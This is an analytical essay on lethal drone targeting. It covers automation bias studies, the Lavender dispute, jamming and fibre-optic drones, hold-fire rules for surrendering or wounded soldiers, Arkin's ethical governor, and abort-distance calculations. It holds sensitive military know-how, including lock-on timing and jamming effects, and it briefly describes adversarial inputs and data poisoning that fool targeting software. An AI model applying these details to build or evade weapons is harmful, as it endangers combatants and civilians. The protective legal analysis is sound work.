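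Researchers call over-reliance on machine advice automation bias, and the opposite error, rejecting sound machine advice, algorithm aversion. In one case of algorithm aversion, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) blames cognitive overload and thinks better automation might have prevented the disaster.

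Horowitz and Kahn measured deference to advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of these rounds, but this figure understates the influence of contrary advice because it includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer. People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. Their predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

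In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate, using a statistical model, that when the AI was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow it. They suggest that training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish this.

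Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. An operator who rejects a correct nomination lets a lawful target go, but one who rejects a correct warning that a man has his hands up may kill him. Confirmation systems produce both kinds of advice, so training operators simply to distrust the machine would be a mistake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In the experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then had to remember which symbol one of the images had carried, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision about firing a missile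 62 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, little better than guessing. The researchers deliberately made the task ambiguous and did not intend it to resemble real targeting.

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had Australian military cadets watch film of people approaching and decide whether to shoot, with a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the labels made no significant difference in the first round, which had 54 cadets, or in the second, for which the researchers darkened and blurred the film. The second round had only 27 cadets, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

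The cadets did often make the wrong decision when a man in military clothing produced an unusually shaped camera. In the researchers' model, with clear film and a wrong label on screen, the chance of a correct decision is 32 per cent for the camera, compared with 94 per cent when the man produces a rifle. A correct label barely changes these figures. Someone confirming an attack on a soldier would often have to judge a similar scene, in which a man in uniform is holding something unclear.

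Soldiers may also be more sceptical of machines than civilians expect. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. Even if soldiers approve fewer of the targets an AI nominates, they may not approve the right ones. If detailed explanations make people more willing to accept a nomination, they help only when the nomination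 is correct.

These findings are easier to reconcile if people defer to AI most when they cannot see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, while the Australian cadets could watch a person's hands. Horowitz and Kahn also found that participants switched more often in the harder rounds. If so, image quality matters at least as much as the operator's attitude to AI. An operator looking at a man six pixels high is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

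None of these experiments involved surrender, and the West Point study could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. These may be the most dangerous errors here, because an operator who has seen the software detect raised hands many times may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the soldier is still fighting. The display could reduce this risk by distinguishing "no sign of surrender detected" from "picture too poor to tell".

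Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best remedies for automation bias prompt people to check the machine's output for themselves. A designer could ask the operator to record what the person is doing before the display shows the software's assessment. This takes time, which adds to the workload, and it cannot reveal what the software has left out. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap" in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows the commander only one "best" target. If the picture is cropped tightly around one soldier, the operator cannot see that the soldier's platoon is waving a white flag 20 metres away.

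### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most widely cited evidence about review times concerns Lavender, a database system that Israel used in Gaza to nominate suspected militants as targets. It is a decision aid and cannot fire at anyone. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a nomination before approving it. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), mentions the same figure and says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign.

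A list of 37,000 names encourages short reviews because each extra minute per name adds more than 600 hours of work. One person could review the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds per name, and would need three years at ten minutes per name. A military can hire more reviewers, but that does not reduce the total hours of work.

The Israeli military rejected the account in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, also credits the military with procedures that promote critical use of such systems. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably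 wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

If that is right, the main problem was the policy operators were following, which better training against automation bias would not have fixed. Either way, the Lavender dispute is about whether a man belonged to an armed group. A reviewer can settle that hours before a strike, but cannot know in advance whether the man will be lying wounded when the weapon arrives. Fifteen seconds spent on a live picture can therefore reveal a surrender that 20 seconds spent on a file cannot.

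### What jamming does to confirmation

To confirm an attack, the operator must receive the drone's picture and send an approval back. A radio jammer beside the target mainly affects the approval, because it drowns out the signal arriving at the drone. In open air, the jamming signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it is 100 times as strong when the drone is 500 metres away as when it is 5 kilometres away. The operator may still see the soldier clearly but be unable to get a command to the drone.

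If the jammer cuts the link before the operator approves the attack, the soldier is safe and the military loses the chance to attack. If it cuts the link after approval, the operator cannot withdraw the approval, even if they see the soldier surrender. Whether the drone still attacks then depends on how its designers programmed it to respond to a lost link. Jamming a weapon that requires confirmation is therefore a good defence for soldiers who are fighting, but it may endanger a soldier who surrenders after the operator has approved the attack.

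In the war in Ukraine, one response to jamming has been a drone that finishes the attack without a link to its pilot. The pilot picks the target on a screen while the link still works, then software locks onto that part of the image and steers the drone the rest of the way. This resembles the "fire and forget" missiles that *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) describes as commonplace. The pilot of an aircraft identifies the target, and the missile attacks it without further human involvement.

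A drone that tracks a target by itself after the pilot locks on can satisfy the requirement for human confirmation, since a person has chosen the individual. But if the pilot locks on at 1 kilometre, a drone flying at 25 metres a second spends the next 40 seconds beyond anyone's control. A stronger jammer that forces the pilot to lock on at 2 kilometres doubles that to 80 seconds and makes the soldier appear half as large in the picture. The tracking software follows a shape and does not assess whether the soldier has dropped his rifle. It may also lose him behind a tree and start following the man next to him, whom nobody approved as a target.

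Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jamming does not affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. This is a much better response to jamming for protecting people who surrender, because the pilot can both confirm the attack and call it off afterwards.

A fibre spool adds weight and limits the drone's range. A 15-kilometre spool could not reach the trench 20 kilometres away in the earlier example. The fibre can also snag or break, and several drones circling over the same trench could tangle their lines. Fibre therefore suits a single drone with its own pilot better than a swarm whose operators share a queue of requests. Even with a working fibre link, a person trying to surrender is not protected if the pilot does not look or chooses to ignore the surrender.

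### The military objection

Schmitt and Thurnher, two US military lawyers, predicted that "operational realities" would probably lead the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. They argued that human control requires many people, that an enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and weapon, and that future combat may move too fast for human operators. In their view, a force without fully autonomous weapons would then always react more slowly than its enemy and lose the initiative.

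The argument that confirmation takes too long is strongest for missile defence. In 15 seconds, a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 15 kilometres, whereas a soldier running at 4 metres a second covers 60 metres. Waiting for confirmation may let the soldier reach cover, but usually the only consequence is a failed attack. The delay can lead to friendly deaths if the soldier is about to fire at friendly troops, or if a large assault produces more confirmation requests than the operators can answer. In those cases, a force could rely on weapons whose users can see the enemy, but it might still lose soldiers whom a faster drone would have saved. Nobody has produced a good public estimate of how many such deaths there would be.

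Fibre-optic cables weaken the argument that lost links make confirmation impractical at short range, but they do little for attacks at long range. If a long-range drone loses its link, it must either rely on an approval given earlier or not attack. An enemy can also interfere with a drone that needs no human confirmation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that electronic warfare, data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the software can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. An enemy who deceives an autonomous weapon may cause it to attack the wrong person, while an enemy who jams a request for confirmation only prevents an attack.

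The objection that human confirmation requires too many staff has weakened since 2013. Schmitt and Thurnher cited an estimate that a single Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, needed at least 55 people. In the queueing example, four operators can answer requests from ten drones, though that leaves out launch crews and relief shifts. AI also saves staff on other tasks. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven targeting system performed as well with 20 people as a cell that needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A military that saves that many staff can assign some of them to confirm attacks.

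Another objection is that humans are unreliable. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes. This is a good reason not to rely on the operator alone, but a weaker reason to remove the operator, because under the procedure described here an attack needs both the software's nomination and the operator's approval. The operator makes things worse only by overriding a correct warning, or if commanders relax other safeguards because they assume the operator is checking.

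Slowing attacks may have some value. Shereshevsky notes that armed forces often hold back from attacking lawful targets, sometimes because they lack the capacity to attack them all, and argues that AI threatens this restraint by identifying lawful targets much faster. A rule that limits each operator to four decisions a minute preserves some of that restraint. Militaries will see the delay as a disadvantage, and under pressure they can reduce it by shortening the review or approving whole groups of targets at once.

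## Holding fire when a person's posture or behaviour changes

An operator who has approved an attack may lose the radio link, look away or fail to notice when the targeted soldier drops his rifle. Under a hold-fire default, the weapon's software suspends the attack when it detects such a change, and a human decides whether to resume. The default suits weapons whether or not they need confirmation for each attack, and a hold can begin without a radio link. Whether the attack stops in time depends on how late the person's posture or behaviour changes and how quickly the weapon can break off.

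### Which signs trigger a hold, and for how long

The signs that trigger a hold can be less strict than the legal conditions for protection, because a hold only gives a human time to look and does not determine whether the person is hors de combat. The table gives one possible list of signs, with illustrative durations. Its last column assumes the drone described earlier, which flies at 25 metres a second.

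| Sign | What else it could be | How long it must last | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | Climbing, throwing, waving to comrades | 1 second | 25 m |
| Dropped weapon | Discarding a jammed rifle | 1 second | 25 m |
| Collapse | Diving for cover | 2 seconds | 50 m |
| No movement | Hiding, aiming, sleeping | 8 seconds | 200 m |

Any one of these signs should be enough for the weapon to hold fire. If the software required both raised hands and a dropped weapon, it would miss a startled soldier who puts his arms up with a rifle still slung across his chest. But gunfire from the person should override the sign because, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out, recognised gestures of surrender involve giving up the means to do harm.

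The list leaves out white flags and shouts because many drones would miss them. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) note that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to pick out a coloured marking such as a red cross. Such a sensor could also miss a white flag, and a small drone is unlikely to detect a shout over the noise of its own motors.

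Software that holds fire after only a brief sign of surrender will produce more false alarms. Suppose it checks a soldier once a second during a 20-second approach, with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If one alarm is enough, the weapon will wrongly hold fire in 64 per cent of attacks on soldiers who are still fighting. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to about 4 per cent but delays the hold by one second. Both figures are rough because errors in successive checks are unlikely to be independent. A strap that looks like a raised arm in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

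Lack of movement is the least useful sign. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, observe that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in a fight but not one asleep in his barracks. The two may look identical on camera. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons treat a person's visible condition as a kind of protective emblem and, if possible, tell the operator when they recognise it. That would shift the burden of identification from wounded people to their attackers, but the weapon would still have to distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush.

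Designers could avoid this problem by reversing the test. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or be restricted to attacking people who are clearly not incapacitated. A weapon built on the second principle would attack only people who were walking, running or handling a weapon. It would spare an unconscious man without having to detect that he was unconscious. The drawback is that it would also spare a sniper who kept still, and soldiers would soon learn to lie down when they heard a drone.

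### Lifting a hold, and what to do about groups

A hold should not expire by itself. An unconscious man can't make a new sign, so software that resumed the attack after 30 seconds without one would still kill him. It could also kill a surrendering soldier who lowered his arms because they were tired. Only a human who has seen a current picture should be able to lift the hold. A soldier who picks his rifle up again may lose his protection, but a human should still make that judgement. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can lift the hold, so the drone has to leave, land or disarm itself.

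One man's surrender does not protect the rest of his platoon, since Article 41 applies to each person separately. Umbrello and Wood read the official commentary on the Protocol to mean that harm to someone hors de combat does not breach Article 41 if he was hurt because he was close to the fighting and nobody made him the object of attack. On that reading, a drone could lawfully attack a man firing four metres from a soldier who had surrendered, even if the attack might hurt that soldier.

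A wider hold still makes sense because soldiers often surrender together. Once one raises his hands, the others are much more likely to follow soon. The weapon could hold fire on everyone in the group except those still shooting, and on them too if the blast would reach the man who has surrendered. An operator could then look at the group and approve attacks on particular members.

### How likely must surrender be before the weapon holds?

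No camera gives certainty, so designers need a rule for how much doubt is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a person is hors de combat, given everything the sensors have picked up. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful engagement and *F* the cost of a false hold. Attacking has an expected cost of *p* × *W*, because it does harm of this kind only if the person was protected. Holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The weapon should hold when attacking costs more:

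*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*)

If a wrongful engagement counts 19 times as much as a false hold, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent, so the weapon may attack only when the person is at least 95 per cent likely to be a lawful target.

Suppose now that 2 per cent of the people a weapon is about to attack are surrendering. The software detects 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others, counted over the whole approach. In 10,000 attacks, the results would be:

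| | Surrendering | Still fighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon holds | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Weapon attacks | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The weapon holds fire in 6.7 per cent of attacks. Only 27 per cent of those holds are correct, but that is far above the 5 per cent threshold. The weapon still kills one surrendering person in ten. If each false hold counts as 1 and each wrongful engagement as 19, the errors total 870 with the hold and 3,800 without it. The hold would be worth having as long as a wrongful engagement counted more than about 2.7 times as much as a false hold.

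The result depends heavily on how common surrender is. If only one person in 1,000 were surrendering, an alarm would raise *p* to 1.8 per cent, and the formula would allow the weapon to attack a man whom its software had flagged as having his hands up. This is a good reason to make clear signs trigger a hold whatever the calculated probability, and to use the formula only for ambiguous signs such as a fall.

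Once more than a third of the people present are hors de combat, *p* exceeds 5 per cent even for someone who triggers no alarm. In the earlier example of a collapsing trench that no infantry or medics could reach, 45 per cent were hors de combat after six hours. By then, a weapon with this detector should need a human's approval to attack anyone there.

The detection figures are themselves uncertain. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The same criticism applies to anyone who relies on a single detection rate. A detector that finds 90 per cent of raised hands in daylight may find far fewer in smoke and hardly any unconscious people.

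The humans who lift the holds can also undo much of the benefit. Because 73 per cent of the alarms they see are false, they may get used to lifting holds. If they wrongly lifted one correct hold in ten, 18 more surrendering people would die, in addition to the 20 whom the software missed. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human error. One frequent cause was that people wrongly read hostile intent into behaviour. An operator could make the same mistake by wrongly believing that a flagged soldier is reaching for a weapon.

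### Two earlier designs

Since the 2000s, engineers have been working on software that can veto an attack. The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed with colleagues in research for the US Army. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out.

The governor turns sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". It first checks these against a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If none applies, it checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack, and blocks the attack if they don't. If they do, it looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the procedure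 reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The governor also provides for a hold-fire threshold. The sensors must supply a measure of certainty for each person or object. Before the mission, a human sets the level of certainty required for an attack. If the certainty is below that level, the robot can try to get a better look.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an armed uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, it found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would destroy a convoy and spare a nearby hospital and block of flats, but might kill the people in a taxi. Neither scenario included anyone surrendering or wounded. The simulation showed that the software could apply rules to correct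 information, but the team assumed that a robot could get that information in battle.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had handed in the project and received little or no feedback, though the US Defense Department kept talking to him. He later adapted the idea for health care. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics website, he described an "intervening" governor to manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

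Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything ethics permits or requires. They think the complexity of that reasoning could introduce fatal errors. They propose a simpler "minimally-just" AI that blocks attacks using a short list of hard-coded prohibitions. A human chooses the target, and the weapon does not carry out the order if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol or site, a sign of surrender, or someone hors de combat.

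A suppressor is close to a hold-fire default. Its main attraction is that it can only stop attacks, so a soldier whose surrender it misses is in the same danger as he would be without it, unless commanders trust the suppressor enough to send the weapon on riskier missions.

Galliott and Scholz discuss how an enemy could fool the software. In one experiment they cite, researchers altered stop signs to look worn, and an image classifier labelled every one of them as a speed limit sign. Other researchers found that a more realistic system, which first locates signs in the whole scene, recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a universal way of defeating such systems outside the laboratory, but they call for more research and for open access to the code and data.

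One proposed response to the worry about misuse of the Red Cross emblem is to limit the suppressor to unexpected protected objects and behaviour. The humans who plan the attack deal with anything they already know about. This works for a hospital but is dangerous for surrender. A commander who expected fake surrenders could treat raised hands as already considered, which would switch off the safeguard for sincere surrenders too.

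Galliott and Scholz present a concept and report no test of surrender recognition. In follow-up work, Scholz, Devitt and colleagues propose a communications network for sharing information about protected people and places. They describe it as a first step, with trials still to come.

The evidence from products is also thin. According to the Australian engineering magazine Create, the battlefield software Athena AI identifies people and objects that soldiers must not target, including enemy troops who have surrendered. This describes the product's purpose, not a measured detection rate. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used Athena AI in experiments with Australian cadets, but they measured how its labels influenced people's decisions, not how well it recognised surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* mentions South Korean sentry systems that can reportedly demand surrender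 aloud and recognise several signs of it. These claims concern fixed guns guarding a position, an easier setting than that of a drone moving over a trench.

### Does a person's helplessness depend on the attacker?

Umbrello and Wood argue that whether a person is out of the fight depends on what the attacker can do as well as on the person's own condition, which is all that a list of signs covers. Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", and under the official commentary a defenceless adversary is hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. Umbrello and Wood think this goes too far, since soldiers under artillery fire are often defenceless and still lawful targets. They would replace "defenceless" with "powerless", meaning unable to harm the enemy in any way.

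In Umbrello and Wood's main example, set in the 1991 Gulf War, a brigade of Coalition tanks meets an isolated Iraqi platoon that has only small arms and no apparent means of calling for help. The Iraqis are healthy and have not offered to surrender, but they cannot harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews may ignore, disarm or capture the Iraqis but may not simply kill them. If Coalition infantry were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis could shoot at them and would be lawful targets again.

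The same reasoning produces odd results for drones. Suppose an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, passes over a heavily armed enemy company in remote hills on its way to attack an insurgent leader. The fighters cannot harm the drone, so Umbrello and Wood conclude that they are arguably hors de combat. If the same drone were protecting a team of US Navy SEALs on the ground, it could attack the fighters.

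A rifle platoon with no other troops nearby might face an armoured ground robot that bullets cannot damage. If only the robot counts as the platoon's opponent, the platoon is powerless and the robot must hold fire. Every improvement in armour would then protect more healthy, armed soldiers from attack, and a force with invulnerable machines could not use them against isolated infantry until the situation changed. If the robot's whole army counts as the opponent, the platoon has plenty of power, because it can walk to the nearest enemy post and attack it tomorrow. The argument then covers only soldiers who cannot reach the fighting. Umbrello and Wood give the example of a train carrying tanks and their crews, stranded because every strong bridge ahead has been destroyed.

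Attackers may lawfully strike a troop train far from the front, even though the soldiers on board are not yet part of any battle. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to this objection. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about the Iraqi platoon.

Surrendering and wounded people lose their protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A tank crew can order surrendering soldiers to throw down their rifles and see whether they obey. A one-way attack drone usually cannot give orders, so soldiers who run from it might be trying to escape or just looking for cover, and they have no way to show that they are complying.

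Wood has since taken a narrower view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which he wrote alone. He calls the commentary's position on defenceless adversaries "arguably incorrect", reasoning that superior firepower cannot force anyone to stop fighting. Soldiers who have not been detained or incapacitated can still choose whether to continue, he argues, even if continuing means certain death. This leaves little room for protecting the Iraqi platoon, and it seems the better reading of the law, because soldiers could otherwise gain protection without giving anything up.

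The attacker's power still matters for the hold-fire threshold. If the platoon cannot hurt the robot or anyone nearby, a false hold does very little harm. If a wrongful engagement then counts as 99 times worse than a false hold, the threshold falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The assumed surrender rate of 2 per cent would exceed that threshold, so the robot would hold fire until it had seen each person clearly, even where the law does not require it to wait.

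Umbrello and Wood's practical conclusion also still holds. They argue that commanders must be able to change the criteria quickly because no single standard will suit every weapon or battle. An unarmed man in a trench may be fetching ammunition while the trench is still under assault, but after its capture he is probably a prisoner.

### Is a hold required by law?

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 41 has no such rule, only the "should be recognized" test. So once an attacker has established that a man is an enemy soldier, a 5 per cent chance that he is unconscious does not automatically forbid the attack.

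Umbrello and Wood stress that this test is objective and does not depend on what the attacker noticed. Wood adds in his later article that combatants have a positive duty to determine a person's status as far as the available evidence allows. Together these points make a good case that the law requires holding fire when the signs are clear. If a weapon's camera shows a man raising his empty hands and its software can detect this, it is hard to argue that nobody should have recognised his surrender.

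The legal case for holding fire is much weaker when the signs are ambiguous. Article 41 protects those who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, and a general rule of holding fire in case of doubt would make that word redundant. A soldier who drops to the ground might be wounded, but a reasonable infantryman who saw him fall would often be entitled to keep shooting. Holding fire whenever someone falls, or whenever there is a 5 per cent chance that a person is protected, is therefore mostly a matter of policy. A state could adopt that policy because its machines are less perceptive than infantry, or because waiting puts a machine at risk rather than one of its soldiers.

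The difference matters for design because a commander may relax a policy during an assault but not the law. Arkin's governor stores the laws of war separately from the rules for a particular mission, and changing the legal constraints requires special permission from two people. A weapon could similarly have a fixed rule to hold fire when someone raises their hands, while letting commanders adjust the rules for people who fall or stay still.

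Criminal liability is narrower than the duty not to attack people who are hors de combat. Umbrello and Wood point out that the Protocol makes such an attack a war crime only if the attacker knows the person's status. A detector that records "hands raised" just before an operator lifts the hold on firing could provide evidence of that knowledge, so a military worried about prosecution might prefer a weapon without one. The objective test in Article 41 only partly addresses this problem, because the attack could still be unlawful and the state could still be responsible for it.

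### What false holds cost

In the worked example, the weapon wrongly holds fire on 490 of the 9,800 soldiers who are still fighting. If each of these errors wasted a one-way drone, the military would need about 5 per cent more drones to make the same number of attacks on these soldiers. Drones that can circle while an operator checks the target would reduce this waste.

Reviewing holds takes much less staff time than confirming every attack. At 15 seconds each, 670 reviews take just under 3 hours, while 10,000 confirmations take almost 42. However, no human looks at the 20 surrendering people whom the software misses. Combining the two safeguards would give some of them another chance of being noticed, but it would remove the time saving.

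One way to interpret the ratio of 19 is to compare deaths. The most serious result of a false hold is that the spared soldier kills a friendly soldier. If that death counts the same as the death of a protected person, and one false hold in 19 leads to such a death, then a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a false hold. False holds may be far more dangerous during an enemy assault. If one in three led to a death, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent, and the 27 per cent probability after an alarm would only just exceed it. If one in two did, the threshold would be about 33 per cent, and the weapon would attack under the formula.

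An assault would probably also produce more false alarms, because attacking soldiers repeatedly throw themselves to the ground, and any who faked surrender would trigger more. At the original ratio of 19 and the same surrender rate, the hold would remain worthwhile until about 35 per cent of the soldiers still fighting triggered it. Commanders might abandon it long before that, because they would see the lost attacks immediately but might never learn whom it had saved.

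These calculations can justify switching off an ambiguous trigger in an emergency, but not attacking someone who has clearly surrendered.

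## Checking again before impact and breaking off the attack

A hold-fire rule protects a soldier only if the weapon checks him again after the attack has begun and can still abort without hitting him. Both steps have to fit into the last seconds of the approach. Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to stop some attacks that are under way.

### Who has to stop the attack?

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, or if the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that the rule matters because the people who plan an attack are often not the people who carry it out. If an aircrew on its way to bomb a command centre sees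 a protective emblem on the building, it must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation that the building is a military target. Without that confirmation, the crew may not bomb it.

Planners have the same duty to check again and break off an attack. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that a convoy was military. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, the planners called off all further attacks. NATO aircraft had already struck the convoy several times by then. Quéguiner notes that the planners could still be liable for not doubting the target sooner.

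The wording of Article 57(2)(b) does not clearly cover a surrendering soldier. The article mainly protects civilians, and Quéguiner's examples of special protection are emblems such as the red cross and the signs that mark cultural property. The clause for planners is broader and requires them to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking the target. But Article 41 protects the soldier regardless of Article 57, so if a drone is still on its way when he raises his hands, the attacker must stop it.

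It is harder to say what "apparent" means when no human is watching. If only a human's awareness counted, the duty to break off an attack would never apply to a drone that sent no images to an operator, and a military could avoid the duty by building drones without a radio link. Jensen, an American law professor, opposes a general requirement for human judgement in targeting, but argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or develops itself. On this view, a surrender is apparent once the software detects it, even if no human sees it.

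A weapon's camera may record a man with his hands up while its software cannot interpret the picture. Attacking him may still violate Article 41, depending on whether "the circumstances" in that article include the commander's choice to send that weapon.

Lawyers also differ on when the duty to cancel ends. Jensen writes that attackers must keep applying the law until launch, and that they cannot recall some weapons, such as artillery shells, after that. Quéguiner applies the duty after launch too if the weapon can still change course. The ICRC goes further, saying that designers must let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It adds that a weapon's speed is no excuse, since the attacker may have had to choose another feasible weapon that would have let a human intervene. The ICRC makes this argument about harm to civilians, so applying it to surrendering soldiers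 extends it beyond what the ICRC argued. Still, a duty that ended at launch would not cover the more than 13 minutes the example drone needs to reach a trench 20 kilometres away.

### The last useful abort distance

An abort takes several steps. The sensor has to take a new picture, a person or program has to assess it, a command has to reach the controls, and the weapon then has to turn away or disarm its warhead. The weapon keeps moving throughout, so there is a distance inside which starting an abort is pointless:

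last useful abort distance = speed × total delay

Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice a gesture and decide, the radio link takes 0.5 seconds, and the drone takes 1.5 seconds to turn away. At 25 metres a second, the drone flies 175 metres in those 7 seconds. Onboard software that assesses the picture in 0.5 seconds needs no link, which reduces the total to 2 seconds. The table adds a missile that flies at 300 metres a second, with the same assumed delays.

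| Who checks | Total delay | Drone at 25 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human operator | 7 seconds | 175 m | 2,100 m |
| Software on board | 2 seconds | 50 m | 600 m |

In the running example, the soldier raises his hands when the drone is 200 metres away. An operator who is already looking at him can abort the attack with one second to spare. If the operator relies on an alert that the software sends only after the hands have been up for a second, there is no time to spare. The re-verification at 125 metres described earlier would save the soldier only if software carried it out, because an operator who started looking at that point would complete the abort two seconds after impact.

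A single check at 125 metres would also miss anyone who surrendered when the drone was 100 metres away. The software should repeat the check until the drone is too close for aborting to protect the person. If it checks once a second, up to a second may pass between a gesture and the next check, and the drone may fly as much as 25 metres further in that time.

Speed can matter more than accuracy in breaking off an attack. Suppose soldiers who surrender to an approaching drone do so at a random moment in its last 10 seconds. An operator who never misses a gesture, but needs 7 seconds in all to break off the attack, can save 30 per cent of them. Software that waits one second for the gesture to persist, and needs 3 seconds in all, can save 63 per cent even if it detects only 90 per cent of gestures. This favours a hold-fire default that starts without waiting for the operator.

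The missile's operator would have to recognise a surrender from more than two kilometres away. With the camera assumed earlier, a standing man would be about one pixel high at that distance, or 14 pixels with tenfold zoom. A fast missile is therefore a poor choice against people who might surrender, whatever software it carries.

A slower approach is the simplest way to gain time. At 10 metres a second, the operator's abort distance falls from 175 to 70 metres. But the drone then takes 50 seconds instead of 20 to cover the last 500 metres, and soldiers who are still fighting have longer to shoot it down or take cover.

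These delays are also averages. If one abort decision in ten takes the operator 8 seconds or more, a drone needs 250 metres to stop in time in nine cases out of ten. A weapon designed around the average delay will often stop too late.

### Ways to break off

The table compares four ways to abort an attack after an on-board check. The assumptions are that the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, that disarming or detonating the warhead takes 0.1 seconds, and that fragments are dangerous within 30 metres.

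| Method | Latest distance to start | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wave-off and return to circling | 50 m | An armed drone overhead |
| Steering 50 metres to one side | about 90 m | An explosion or a live warhead on the ground |
| Self-destruction in the air | 45 m | Falling fragments |
| Disarming without turning | 15 m | A falling drone with its explosive on board |

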